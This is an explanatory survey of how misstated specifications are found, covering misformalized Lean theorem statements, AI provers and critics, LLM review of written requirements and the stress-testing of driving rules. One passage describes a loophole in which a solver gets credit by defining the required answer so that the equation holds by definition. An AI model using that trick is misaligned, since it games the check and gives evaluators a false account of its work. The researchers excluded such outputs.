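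Most of the gaps in the papers are trivial, and a specialist would fill them without noticing. One is in a theorem about random sets by Keith Frankston, Jeff Kahn, Bhargav Narayanan and Jinyoung Park. Suppose a random set includes each item of a collection independently, with probability p. For a property such as "the set contains at least one item", the threshold p_c is the value of p at which the random set has the property half the time. The theorem gives an upper bound on p_c that is a product with log ℓ as one factor, where ℓ is the size of the largest set that has the property but would lose it if any item were removed.

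If the collection has two items, a minimal set with "at least one item" has size 1, so ℓ = 1 and log ℓ = 0. The theorem as printed then implies that p_c is at most 0, but p_c is about 0.29. The authors meant the theorem for ℓ ≥ 2 and did not state this condition. A human reader infers it from context, but in Lean the statement as printed is false.

Browning and colleagues did not publish a count of false alarms. The eleven real mistakes could have come with five false alarms or five hundred, and the audit would be much less useful to a busy reviewer with five hundred. They also did not break the results down by pass, so it is unclear whether GPT 5.6 Sol found mistakes that Claude Fable had missed, or whether the third pass still found new ones, which would suggest that a fourth might too. It is even harder to know how many flaws all three passes missed.

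Some indirect evidence suggests that few errors remain. The statements went live on LeanEval, a public leaderboard for AI provers, on 17 August 2026, and the team knew of no further misformalizations when it wrote the paper. By 2 October, outside groups had submitted accepted proofs for 40 of the 50. A false statement has no proof, so those 40 are true as written, though some might claim less than the paper does; the other ten could still be false.

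### Provers that test every statement

Nobody can get that reassurance for an open conjecture. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau et al., 2026) describes a public collection of Lean statements, including many unsolved problems, that Google DeepMind opened in May 2025. Others rely on its wording. When OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the accompanying Lean files used the collection's statement almost unchanged.

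Experts in Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. DeepMind's theorem prover AlphaProof and similar systems also regularly try to prove and disprove statements across the whole collection. Firsching and colleagues report that when a system succeeds, inspection usually shows that the statement was misformalized. The maintainers then correct the statement, and the systems try again.

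Published counts of the collection differ. Firsching and colleagues, whose paper cites web pages consulted as late as 30 October 2026, give 7,559 statements and 291 corrected misformalizations. Browning and colleagues give 3,604 statements and 511 merged corrections as of 2 October 2026. The larger total includes thousands of small tests and helper statements that the project's website hides by default, and these probably account for much of the difference. Neither paper explains why the earlier count has more corrections. Some statements needed several corrections, so the two correction figures may measure different things.

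Firsching and colleagues sort the 291 cases into six types, grouped into three levels by where the error arose. At the translation level, the informal text is accurate and explicit, but the Lean version departs from it. At the underspecified level, the text is accurate but leaves out a detail. At the source level, the text itself isn't what its author intended.

| Level | Type | Corrected | Example |
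|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | 9 | A misplaced parenthesis changes what equals infinity |
| Translation | Semantic | 103 | The writer forgets that Lean's natural numbers include 0 |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 | A hypothesis in the text is missing from the Lean version |
| Underspecified | Implicit conventions | 23 | The source means "for all large N" but doesn't say "large" |
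| Source | Reporting | 15 | "At most" disappears when a later paper repeats the problem |
| Source | Mathematical | 1 | The problem is trivial without a bound that its author left out |

A semantic error can be hard to see even in a single line. One contributor tried to define polynomials whose coefficients are all odd by requiring the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every i. But in Lean, a polynomial of degree 2 also has a coefficient of x⁵, which is 0 and therefore even. No polynomial meets the definition, so any statement that assumes such a polynomial is vacuous. The corrected version considers only values of i up to the degree.

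A random sample of 100 statements, frozen in spring 2026 and excluding open conjectures, gives a better indication of how common errors are than the number of corrections does. After the release, Firsching and colleagues combined known corrections with manual and AI-assisted checks and found 14 unfaithful statements in the sample, which they regard as a lower bound. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were still valid problems, at least as hard as the intended ones. Four were impossible to prove as written. Three claimed less than they should, and only these could give a prover undeserved credit.

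These 14 cases also show that proof attempts can miss many errors. A proof of one of the seven shifted statements would look ordinary and give a reviewer no reason to suspect the statement. The four impossible statements should be easier to catch, because a disproof would expose any that are false. Yet AlphaProof disproved none of the 100 statements in its baseline runs on this sample, which used a limited search. When a prover finds no disproof, the statement may be faithful, or the prover may not be good enough.

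### Erdős Problem 124

In late November 2025, a prover solved a problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős that had apparently been open for almost 30 years. The problem concerns distinct whole numbers d₁, …, dᵣ, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(dᵢ − 1) add up to at least 1. For example, 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large integer can be written as a sum of powers of these numbers, using each power of each number at most once.

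The mathematician Boris Alexeev gave the Lean statement from Formal Conjectures to Aristotle, a prover built by Harmonic, which returned a complete proof. The statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but the proof didn't use it.

A short argument is enough. It starts by listing all powers of all the bases in increasing order, beginning with a 1 for each base, since d⁰ = 1. For any power x on the list, the powers of a single base d that are smaller than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). The fractions 1/(d − 1) total at least 1, so the smaller powers of all the bases together add up to at least x − 1. Each entry is therefore at most 1 more than the sum of the smaller entries, and by Brown's criterion, a known result, every positive integer is a sum of different entries.

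The argument works only if the list of powers includes the ones, which are the zeroth powers of the bases. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, the documentation for this part of the collection, now gives two versions of the problem. The harder version, which Erdős published in 1996 with Stefan Burr, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Winnie Li, requires that the bases have no common factor and counts only powers from dᵏ upward, for some k of at least 1. Starting at dᵏ excludes the ones, so the smaller powers can fall short of x − 1 and the argument fails. Erdős left both conditions out of two collections of problems that appeared under his name alone in 1997, and Aristotle solved the problem as stated in those collections.

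*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) treats this as a misformalization that nobody noticed until an AI system found a trivial proof. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogs Erdős's problems, disagrees. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a discussion thread among Lean users, he calls the result a correct proof of an easy problem that Erdős did ask but few people had seriously tried. He adds that Erdős may have had the harder version in mind and miswritten it, but says this is "pure speculation".

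Bloom's reading fits the record better. The Lean statement matched the 1997 text closely enough for the proof to settle it, so if there was an error, Erdős made it. He died in 1996, so he can't confirm whether there was one. The episode does show that a prover can reveal a mismatch without being told to look for one, though a person who knew the 1996 paper had to explain what the mismatch was.

### A sphere that isn't Hausdorff

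Formal Conjectures had a plainer loophole in a problem about four-dimensional shapes. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model edits a Lean file, runs it and tries again until an independent validator accepts a proof or a disproof. The researchers ran it on 236 problems that the collection listed as open, and it settled eight, two of them only after they had corrected the statement. It also produced several short disproofs of famous conjectures, which exposed errors in the formal versions.

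One of these was a variant of the Poincaré conjecture for smooth four-dimensional manifolds, which are spaces that look like ordinary four-dimensional space up close. The conjecture claims that if such a manifold is homotopy equivalent to a sphere, a loose kind of sameness that allows stretching and collapsing, then it also matches the sphere in a much stricter sense.

The formal statement left out the condition that a manifold is Hausdorff, meaning that any two distinct points have neighborhoods that don't overlap. Mathematicians normally take this condition for granted, but Lean's library treats it as a separate assumption. A number line with two different zeros violates it, because every interval around either zero contains the same nonzero numbers close to zero. Without the condition, the statement also covered spaces that are homotopy equivalent to the sphere but clearly different from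 it. Such a space refutes the conjecture as written but has no bearing on the intended one. Another contributor independently added the missing condition to the collection, along with a Lean proof that the old statement was false.

Moalla and colleagues list similar defects in other problems. One formal statement allowed the smallest area of a triangle to be negative. Another required a single number as the answer for every N, although the right answer grows with N.

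They also describe a loophole that a solver could exploit to get credit. Some problems require a value, which the solver supplies as a definition in the Lean file. If the task is to find how large some quantity can get, the solver can define the answer as "however large this quantity can get". The equation to prove is then true by definition, and Lean accepts the proof. Moalla and colleagues did not count such outputs as solutions and rewrote some statements to rule them out.

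A prover may also report a bad statement instead of exploiting it. In *Ax-Prover*, Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues (2026) tested a system of language-model agents on problems from NuminaMath-LEAN, a collection of about 104,000 competition problems, 80.7% of which had been formalized by a model. Some of the theorems were ill-posed, and the system reported the errors even though its task was to prove the theorems.

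### False alarms

Ammanamanchi and colleagues provide the best evidence on how often AI critics raise false alarms. They audited five widely used collections of Lean problems, not all written by experts, in 13 released versions with 10,318 problems in total.

Simple programs that look for known hazards did most of the checking. Lean defines division by zero as 0, for instance, and rounds negative differences of natural numbers up to 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. Formulas that divide or subtract without ruling out these cases often don't mean what their writers think. The programs raised 4,833 warnings and, for 398 of them, also produced a certificate, such as a counterexample or a proof that the assumptions contradict each other. The versions overlap, so either count can include the same flaw several times. Also, 199 warnings come from a single collection that declares statements as axioms, which lets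 a solver "prove" a problem by citing it. That ruins a test of provers, but it isn't an error in what the statements mean.

One flawed statement came from a competition problem about 997 points in the plane. If every pair of points is joined by a segment and each segment's midpoint is colored red, there are at least 1,991 red points. An early Lean version didn't require the points to be different, so all 997 could be the same point, which would leave only one red point.

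Ammanamanchi and colleagues used language models to look for errors that such programs can't detect. They collected 92 problems with known labels and asked the models whether each one contained each of six types of error. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the labeled errors, at a total cost of $6.86, but only 24% of the errors it reported were correct. It did best on wrong definitions and omissions. It did worst on errors in the informal problem itself, and second worst on translations that include everything but distort it.

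These figures probably exaggerate the problem for current critics. A model that noticed a real flaw but assigned it to the wrong type was marked wrong, and GPT-5.2 judged the statements from their text. The models in the *Annals* audit were newer and could test suspected flaws in Lean before reporting them. A critic that has to produce a disproof can't wrongly call a statement false, though it can still misjudge what the authors meant.

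### From theorems to safety rules

None of these audits examined a safety specification, and most relied on an easy test that has no direct counterpart for such specifications. A misstated theorem is often false or trivial, and a prover can show this. The warehouse rule is neither true nor false, so the swinging arm does not contradict it.

One practice from Formal Conjectures does carry over to safety rules. The project encourages contributors who introduce a definition to add small test statements that should hold if the definition is right, and to prove them in Lean. The collection has 2,144 such tests. An engineer could write down consequences that a safety rule should have, for example that no heavy part moves fast within a worker's reach, and let a prover try to derive them from the rule. With the robot rule, the attempt fails, and the swinging arm is the counterexample. This method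 finds only loopholes that violate a consequence someone thought to write down, but short, plain consequences may be easier to think of than a complete rule.

A safety team also has less to compare its formula with than a mathematician does. Mathematicians have a text to start from, although its meaning isn't always settled. Browning and colleagues found that papers in some fields use terms such as "Fourier transform" or "solution" of an equation without making clear which of several definitions applies, and they wrote to authors to find out. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Erdős stated some problems so vaguely that Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each. Still, mathematicians who see two versions side by side usually agree on which one is interesting, while a warehouse manager, an insurer and a worker may disagree about how close the arm should be allowed to swing to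 a person.

Writing an accurate specification has been hard even for software projects with clearer goals than running a warehouse. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that the seL4 developers needed many rounds of revision before their specification matched the behavior they intended.

Of the 291 misformalizations in Formal Conjectures, 252 (87%) arose in translation, so a critic could in principle have found them by comparing the Lean version with the text. The swinging arm is missing from both the formula and the rule in words, so its omission is not a translation error. The closest equivalents in Formal Conjectures are the other 39 misformalizations, in which the text left something out or wasn't what its author meant.

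The *Annals* audit is encouraging about errors of that kind, because the models found missing assumptions in seven papers that had passed peer review at a leading journal. In most of those papers, though, the omission made the theorem false in some small case, such as ℓ = 1, which a model can find by calculation. When a rule omits the arm, somebody has to recognize the resulting behavior as dangerous, because there is no false case to find.

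## Can language models find gaps and contradictions in written requirements?

Most formal specifications begin as requirements in ordinary prose, which an engineer or a language model translates into logic. A faithful translation keeps the flaws in the requirements, such as the missing arm in the warehouse rule.

Translation can also hide a flaw. A formula has one meaning, so a translator of an ambiguous sentence has to choose a reading, and the formula doesn't show that there was a choice. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, warn that a language model may silently pick the reading most common in its training data. *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (2026), an industry report, recommends separating contradictory, ambiguous and underspecified requirements from the rest, because automated checks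 otherwise create false confidence.

Finding errors early also saves money. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that correcting a requirements error costs about 8 times as much during design as during the requirements phase, and more than 1,500 times as much once the system is in operation.

Three types of defect matter most here:

- A requirement is ambiguous if competent readers can take it in different ways. "The robot must slow down near a worker when carrying a crate" leaves open whether the robot or the worker has the crate.
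- A requirement is incomplete if it omits something its authors care about. "The base must stop when a person is within 1 meter" doesn't cover the arm, or when the base may start again.
- A requirement is inconsistent if no behavior satisfies it in some situation that can occur. An example joins the two warehouse rules that conflict when someone stands beside the base: "The base must stay still near people and must leave its aisle within 10 seconds of an alarm."

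An omission usually makes the formal specification too permissive, while a contradiction makes it too strict, because in some situation it forbids everything the system could do. An ambiguity can have either effect, depending on which reading the translator chose.

### Reading for defects

The simplest method is to give a model the requirements and ask it to list the defects. Shefa and colleagues tested ten Claude and GPT models this way on 13 requirements from a NASA design challenge for a robotic device on the International Space Station. Three reviewers, two with decades of experience, had first agreed on which requirements were defective and how. Each model also received a description of the project and reviewed the requirements 100 times.

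In its median run, Claude Opus 4.7 found 33% of the issues the experts had identified (recall), and 48% of the issues it reported matched one of theirs (precision). GPT-5 had higher recall (47%) but lower precision (39%). Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-5.5, released eight months after GPT-5, had a recall of 30%.

The results for Opus 4.7 vary greatly by type of issue. The published rates also reveal how few issues lie behind each figure.

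| Issue | Number of issues | Median share missed | Median share of sound requirements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 4 | 50% | 33% |
| Incomplete | 2 | 50% | 9% |
| Unnecessary | 1 | 100% | 17% |
| Incorrect | 9 | 89% | 0% |
| Departs from the style guide | 10 | 50% | 67% |

These counts are too small to show whether ambiguity or incompleteness is harder to detect. In some runs the model found both incomplete requirements, and in others it found neither. A third of the 30 issues concern style, which hardly affects safety. It is more worrying that the model typically missed eight of the nine incorrect requirements, even though it had the project description. Reviewers called a requirement incorrect if it didn't accurately represent the need behind it, and such a mismatch can easily become a loophole.

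Shefa and colleagues used a plain prompt without examples, so a more elaborate setup might do better. They also tested the models on a second set of requirements, 20 that novices had written in a 20-minute exercise. GPT-5 found 61% of the issues in that set, and Opus 4.7 found 35%.

Research on ambiguity suggests that false alarms are the main problem. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026), which concerns requirements for code generation, every model had a precision of around 50%. One model often found more than 96% of the ambiguous requirements, but it also flagged many clear ones. A model that flags most of a document saves its user little rereading. The models in the study were even worse at locating and resolving ambiguities than at detecting them.

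Some terms are ambiguous only because readers bring different background knowledge to them. *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities* (2026) describes a tool that generates questions about such terms and looks for answers in domain knowledge bases. With GPT-4o-mini, the tool reached F2 scores of 0.74 and 0.76 on two real requirements documents. F2 combines precision and recall, with more weight on recall. Many of the tool's false alarms came from requirements that refer to outside documents missing from the knowledge bases. *ClarifySTL* (2026) describes separate detectors for vague and ambiguous requirements, both of which outperformed unaided language models and non-experts.

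How accurately a model reports contradictions depends heavily on what it must supply with each report. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) examines documents that set rules for AI assistants. When the researchers only asked a model for inconsistencies, it reported 16, none of them valid. They then had the model extract the rules and link related ones, which produced 221 reports, 3 of them valid. Finally, they required each report to include a feasible situation in which two rules of equal authority both apply and no response satisfies both. The model then reported 13 inconsistencies, 5 of them valid, which raised precision to 38.5% at a cost of about $56 instead of $5. Recall is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of the contradictions in such documents.

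### Translating requirements and solving them

That definition of inconsistency concerns two rules at a time, and some contradictions appear only among three or more. Suppose the warehouse has these requirements:

1. While the fire alarm sounds, the base must drive toward the exit.
2. The base must not move while the arm holds a crate.
3. While the fire alarm sounds, the arm must not release a crate it was carrying when the alarm began.

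Let a mean that the alarm is sounding, c that the arm was carrying a crate when the alarm began, h that the arm is holding a crate now, and m that the base is moving. The requirements become a → m, h → ¬m, and (a ∧ c) → h. If the alarm starts while the arm is carrying a crate, a and c are both true.

| Requirements in force | What the robot can do |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Drop the crate and drive |
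| 1 and 3 | Drive with the crate |
| 2 and 3 | Stay put and hold the crate |
| 1, 2 and 3 | Nothing |

A reviewer who compares the requirements in pairs will approve all three. A solver given the three formulas along with a and c reports that no values of h and m satisfy them. It can also identify the smallest group of formulas that conflict. People then have to decide which requirement to change.

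*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that larger sets can have the same problem. For every N of at least 3, it constructs N(N − 1)/2 claims that are consistent in every pair but inconsistent as a whole. A document with 64 requirements has 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples, so a reviewer can't check every small group. The paper also warns that language models become unreliable when they judge a large set all at once. A solver can check the whole set in one query if someone has translated it correctly into formal logic.

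Hall and Eiers built such a pipeline, VERIMED, and ran it on 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which filters a patient's blood. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated the requirements into formulas over a shared list of 85 variables. Most of the formulas had the form "if p holds, then q must follow". The solver then checked for contradictions and vacuous requirements. It also checked whether any state could violate each requirement, and whether the other requirements already implied it.

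The solver found no contradictions, but it found two redundant requirements. Under one of them, the software must stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if the pressure in the vein falls below a limit. But under another requirement, the pressure is always at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit, so the alarm would never go off. An engineer has to find out whether the 22.5 mmHg requirement describes the machine correctly or was perhaps meant as advice on where to set the limit.

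Hall and Eiers then tested the pipeline by rewriting each of the 64 requirements in turn to contain a plausible safety defect. None of these defects made the set contradictory. For example, one defect reversed the rule that the machine must disconnect and sound an alarm when the dialysis fluid is colder than 33°C, but a state with warm fluid still satisfied all the formulas. VERIMED detected 63 of the 64 faults, but only by comparing each altered requirement with the correct original, which the reviewer of a new document does not have.

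A reported contradiction can also come from an error in translating the requirements into formulas. *LTLGuard* (2026) gives an example with three conflicting requirements: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and a request occurs. For some rewordings of the second requirement, the model produced a formula meaning that requests never occur, which directly contradicts the third. The solver reported a contradiction either way, so only someone who read the formulas would have noticed the mistake.

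The best figures for this approach come from SAT-LLM, which combines a language model with a solver. *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it identified conflicting requirements with a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.83, outperforming ChatGPT alone.

The accuracy of the translations varies a great deal. Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, tested a tool called SpecVerify on 58 requirements for nine aerospace systems from Lockheed Martin. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each requirement into properties that a checker could test against C code. For 46 requirements (79%), the properties were logically equivalent to ones that specialists had written by hand. Some of the other 12 weren't errors by the model, because the specialists' logic couldn't express those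 requirements and there were no handwritten properties to compare against.

Wang and colleagues count two misread requirements, but they attribute the misreading they describe to an error in the document. The misreading concerns a system that monitors three redundant signals. The document defines a "miscompare" as a difference between the input signals, but the system actually takes a majority vote. If one signal differs from the other two, the system trusts the two and marks the third as faulty. The model followed the oversimplified definition, and SpecVerify had no step that would reveal the mismatch.

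In another case, the specialists had added an assumption that the aircraft weighs more than zero, which the document doesn't state, and the model added nothing. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models can't improve or extend a requirement, but that is a broad conclusion to draw from one 2024 model whose task was to translate. It's also unclear that the specialists were right to add the assumption without asking. A critic would be more useful if it reported the gap. The specialists also made mistakes. In one component they had connected a constant where a signal belonged, which would have made the checker ignore all inputs above 50.

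Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) report much worse translations in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a systematic review. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. At that rate, a solver would mostly be checking mistranslated requirements.

### Reviewers with and without ChatGPT

In practice, a person will probably review requirements with a model's help, and that help can also do harm. Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*. After a lesson on inspecting requirements, 34 computer engineering undergraduates at the University of Florence inspected two documents, one week apart. The first had 40 requirements for the video game Arkanoid, and the second had 39 for Snake.

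One group of 17 worked unaided in the first session and with ChatGPT in the second, and the other group did the reverse. The researchers matched the groups on the students' self-rated skill at inspecting requirements and at using language models. The sessions took place in May 2025, and the students used GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

The students searched for "smells", which are features of a text that may indicate a defect. The Arkanoid document contained 21 and the Snake document 19, of nine types:

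- in the choice of words, subjective language, optional parts and weak verbs such as "may"
- in the grammar, vague pronouns, passive voice and negative phrases
- in the meaning, logical inconsistencies, conflicting numbers and ambiguities

The students also judged whether each smell was harmful and recorded how long they took. Three of the researchers had agreed on the right answers beforehand. Each student's score was their F1, which gives precision and recall equal weight, averaged over the nine types of smell.

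Students scored about 8% higher without ChatGPT. Using ChatGPT made no significant difference to the time they took or to their judgments of harm. Scores rose in the second session, by about 12% for students who had started without ChatGPT but only about 7% (6% in the paper's summary) for those who had started with it. Broccia and colleagues suggest that students relied on ChatGPT instead of reading closely, and so learned less.

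This evidence is weaker than the paper's subtitle, "Evidence of the Negative Effect of LLMs", might suggest. The 95% credible intervals for the scores with and without ChatGPT overlap. Scores also didn't depend noticeably on how many requirements a student had checked with ChatGPT, which fits poorly with the explanation about reliance. And every student switched tools between the sessions, so the effect of ChatGPT is hard to separate from the effect of the order.

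The result may not carry over to safety engineers either. The participants were novices, the models are now more than a year old, and six of the nine smell types are patterns of wording or grammar. A rule that the snake must not hit the side of the board counts as a smell because it contains "not", although its meaning is clear. Spotting such phrases is a largely different skill from finding loopholes.

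A smaller study found a benefit when a language model explained conflicts and suggested repairs instead of finding the conflicts itself. In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025) asked experts in law, ethics and psychology to repair conflicting rules for a healthcare robot and a forest-monitoring drone. In one example, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes if its user falls, but another rule forbids the call when the emergency level is low. A model checker, a program that explores a system's possible behaviors, found the conflicts. Its output was a bare list of events: a fall, a low emergency level and a series of clock ticks. The language model turned this list into a plain English explanation and suggested two repairs.

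Both groups of experts fixed all four conflicts within the 25-minute limit with the model's help. Each group fixed two without it, on the other set of rules. Only two groups took part, and both used the model for their first task, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The two results are compatible because the students in Florence used ChatGPT to find the defects, whereas the model in the other study explained defects the checker had already found. Hall and Eiers found that models benefit from concrete counterexamples too. They asked Claude 65 questions about what the hemodialysis machine must do in a given state, and let it retry wrong answers. It ended with 55.4% right without feedback, 80.0% when told which requirements its answer violated, and 98.5% when also given a counterexample from the solver.

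### Why missing requirements are hardest to find

Broccia and colleagues did not include missing requirements among their nine types. A reviewer who reads every line will at least come across an ambiguous word or a pair of conflicting sentences, but nothing in the text points to a missing requirement.

Language models have had particular trouble noticing missing text. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether they could identify information removed from a document, and they did poorly. The task became harder when there were fewer omissions, so gaps in a nearly complete specification may be especially hard to find. Performance improved substantially when placeholders marked the gaps.

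A proof may still hold when a specification omits a necessary condition. In *Trust the Spec, Not the Code*, Farchi (2026) describes a specification for bank transfers that an AI model translated into formal notation. The model left out the condition that the source account must belong to the user named as its owner. The specification came with a proof that transfers never change the bank's total funds, and this proof still held because transferring money from a stranger's account doesn't change the total. Farchi noticed the omission on review and could restore the condition because the original text contained it.

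A critic needs a source other than the requirements, such as accident reports, the code, or a test suite, to find a condition that the original text also lacks. A tool called SpecGuard, for example, compares a test suite with the text of a task. The critic can also draw on its general knowledge of warehouses or banks. But a document could always contain more requirements, so a critic that suggests additions can produce an endless list.

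This also makes recall hard to measure. Researchers can count missed omissions only if they know what is missing, and the easiest way to know is to remove it themselves. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) does this with software tasks. An agent receives either the full description or a version with some details removed, and the researchers record whether it asks for more information. Such a test covers details that somebody once wrote down, so its scores give little evidence of how well a critic would find a hazard that nobody on the project has thought of.

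One earlier result seems to contradict this. Mahbub and colleagues, as summarized by Broccia and colleagues, found that GPT-4 was better at identifying incomplete requirements than ambiguous or inconsistent ones. However, a single incomplete requirement often contains signs of what it lacks. A reader can see that "The base must slow down near people" needs a speed and a distance, but if a document never mentions the arm, nothing in the text shows that requirements for it are missing.

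The result with placeholders suggests that engineers could make some omissions visible by drawing up a table before anyone writes the warehouse rules. The table would have a row for each part of the robot and a column for each way of hurting someone, such as striking, crushing or dropping a load. An empty cell in the row for the suction cup would prompt somebody to ask about falling crates. The table wouldn't cover the case of the worker trapped by slipping pallets unless it also had rows for things that aren't part of the robot.

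## What happens when language models stress-test driving rules?

Driving is a good field for testing specifications. A missing requirement isn't visible in the text of a specification, but it can cause a crash on the road, and a simulator can reproduce that crash without hurting anyone. Most researchers use driving rules to look for faults in cars, but the same simulations could also expose faults in the rules.

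### Two kinds of driving specification

Some driving specifications are traffic laws that researchers have rewritten in temporal logic, a formal language for describing what holds over time. Its operators include G ("always") and F ("at some point within a given interval"). *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) uses it for rules about dual carriageways. Language models now do some of this translation. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025), a review, describes TR2MTL, a system that uses GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to turn rules from German traffic law and the Vienna Convention, an international treaty, into formulas.

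In *LawBreaker*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) worked through the regulations that implement China's road traffic safety law. They found 60 relevant rules and could express 57 of them in a version of temporal logic, but existing simulators could test only 24. One rule they couldn't express requires drivers to obey the instructions of ferry staff.

Article 38 of the regulations allows vehicles to pass when the light is green. The corresponding formula, slightly simplified, is:

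```
G( light is green AND junction is near AND nobody ahead has priority
   → F[0,2] speed > 0.5 )
```

Whenever the three conditions hold, the formula requires the car to exceed 0.5 km/h at some point in the next two time steps, but the article only permits cars to go on green.

Other specifications derive safety conditions from physics instead of translating a legal code article by article. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), working at the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed a prominent one, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS formalizes the "duty of care" in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It starts from five common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly, and derives safe distances and the proper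 response when a distance becomes unsafe. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the aim as a set of rules for which collision avoidance is a mathematical theorem.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested a draft of their own rules with an invented scenario. The draft said that a driver who hits the car in front is responsible for the accident. In the scenario, two cars are driving slowly up a hill when the front car slows down and rolls backward into the car behind. Under the draft, the rear driver is responsible, which conflicts with common sense, so they changed the final version to account for the direction each car is moving.

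### How far behind should a car stay?

*SanDRA* (2025), which describes a decision-making system for automated vehicles, quotes the German rule on following distance. The gap must generally be large enough for a driver to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. RSS turns the same idea into a number:

d = max(0, vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B))

Here v is the rear car's speed and u is the front car's speed. During its reaction time ρ, the rear car may still accelerate at rate a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B.

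Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 21 meters while reacting, reaches 22 m/s, and needs another 60.5 meters to stop, for a total of 81.5 meters. The front car needs 25 meters to stop. The safe gap is the difference between the two stopping distances, 81.5 − 25 = 56.5 meters.

If a tree falls across the road and the front car hits it and stops at once, the rear car needs a gap of 81.5 meters, because the front car no longer travels 25 meters while braking. A rear car that has kept only the required 56.5 meters, and brakes no harder than the formula assumes, hits the wreck at about 14 m/s (51 km/h).

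A program can check every step of this scenario and confirm that the rear car obeyed the rule and crashed. It can't determine whether the rule is flawed, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues knew about such cases and write that the proof fails if the front car slows down faster than B. They also consider an infinite B, which gives exactly the 81.5 meters and treats every car ahead as if it were standing still. They reject this as too defensive for normal traffic and argue that regulators should choose the values. *Vision Zero* (2019), a related paper about RSS, says that accidents can still happen through hardware failure, sensing errors, software bugs or an "act of god".

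A regulator could therefore call the crash an accepted risk. At 20 m/s, 81.5 meters is a gap of about four seconds, and on a busy road other drivers would keep moving into it. Another regulator might find the risk unacceptable for a bus following a truck with a loose load. The German text doesn't settle the matter either, since a car that hits a tree hasn't "braked suddenly" in the ordinary sense.

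A simulator in which cars can slow down only by braking, at no more than 8 m/s², would never produce this crash.

### From a rule to a simulation

The general method of writing scenarios and checking them also works for driving, except that the car's software, not the scenario's author, determines what the car does. A language model reads a rule and describes a situation in which it applies. A generator places the situation on a map, a simulator runs it with a driving system controlling one car, and a monitor checks the recorded trip against the rule.

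Deng, Yao and colleagues (2023) built an early version of this pipeline, *TARGET*. They took 98 rules from the Texas Driver Handbook and had GPT-4 fill in a form for each one, with the weather, the road, the other road users and the behavior that the rule requires. They then prompted the model to correct inconsistencies with the rule and to use the form's fixed vocabulary. GPT-4 filled in 71 forms entirely correctly without these further prompts and 90 with them. GPT-3.5 managed only about 30.

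The simulator supported 54 of the rules, which produced 217 scenarios on eight maps. About 90% ran normally. Another 7% didn't compile and 3% stopped with an error, mostly because of apparent bugs in the simulator, which sometimes placed cars below the ground. Students watched videos of 75 scenarios and compared them with the rules. For 50, every student saw at least a partial match, and 23 of those matched completely. Some mismatches came from wet roads that didn't look wet and from maps that labeled broken lines as solid.

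Deng and colleagues ran four driving systems through the scenarios:

| Driving system | Rule violations | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMFN | 119 | 70 | 23 |
| Auto | 104 | 14 | 45 |
| Autoware | 95 | 112 | 27 |
| LAV | 69 | 2 | 70 |

LAV's results show why the last column is necessary. LAV broke the fewest rules and rarely crashed, but it often stopped at empty intersections and failed to reach its destination within 60 seconds. A car that never sets off would break few traffic rules, just as a warehouse robot that never moves satisfies the rule about its base.

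A monitor can help the search by measuring how close each trip came to a violation. LawBreaker uses a standard measure of this margin, called robustness. If speed must always stay below 80 km/h, a trip with a top speed of 78 km/h has a margin of 2, and one that reaches 85 km/h has a margin of −5. When a formula joins two conditions with "and", its margin is the smaller of the two, and with "or" it is the larger. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the period, and "eventually" takes the largest. LawBreaker keeps the scenarios with the smallest margins, alters and recombines them, and runs the new scenarios.

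LawBreaker also splits each law into the different ways of breaking it. For instance, a car can break the yellow-light rule by failing to stop when it has room to, or by hesitating when it has already reached the line. Sun and colleagues wrote all the formulas by hand, without a language model. Apollo, the driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, broke 14 of the 24 testable laws, and 173 of the test cases that broke a law also caused an accident.

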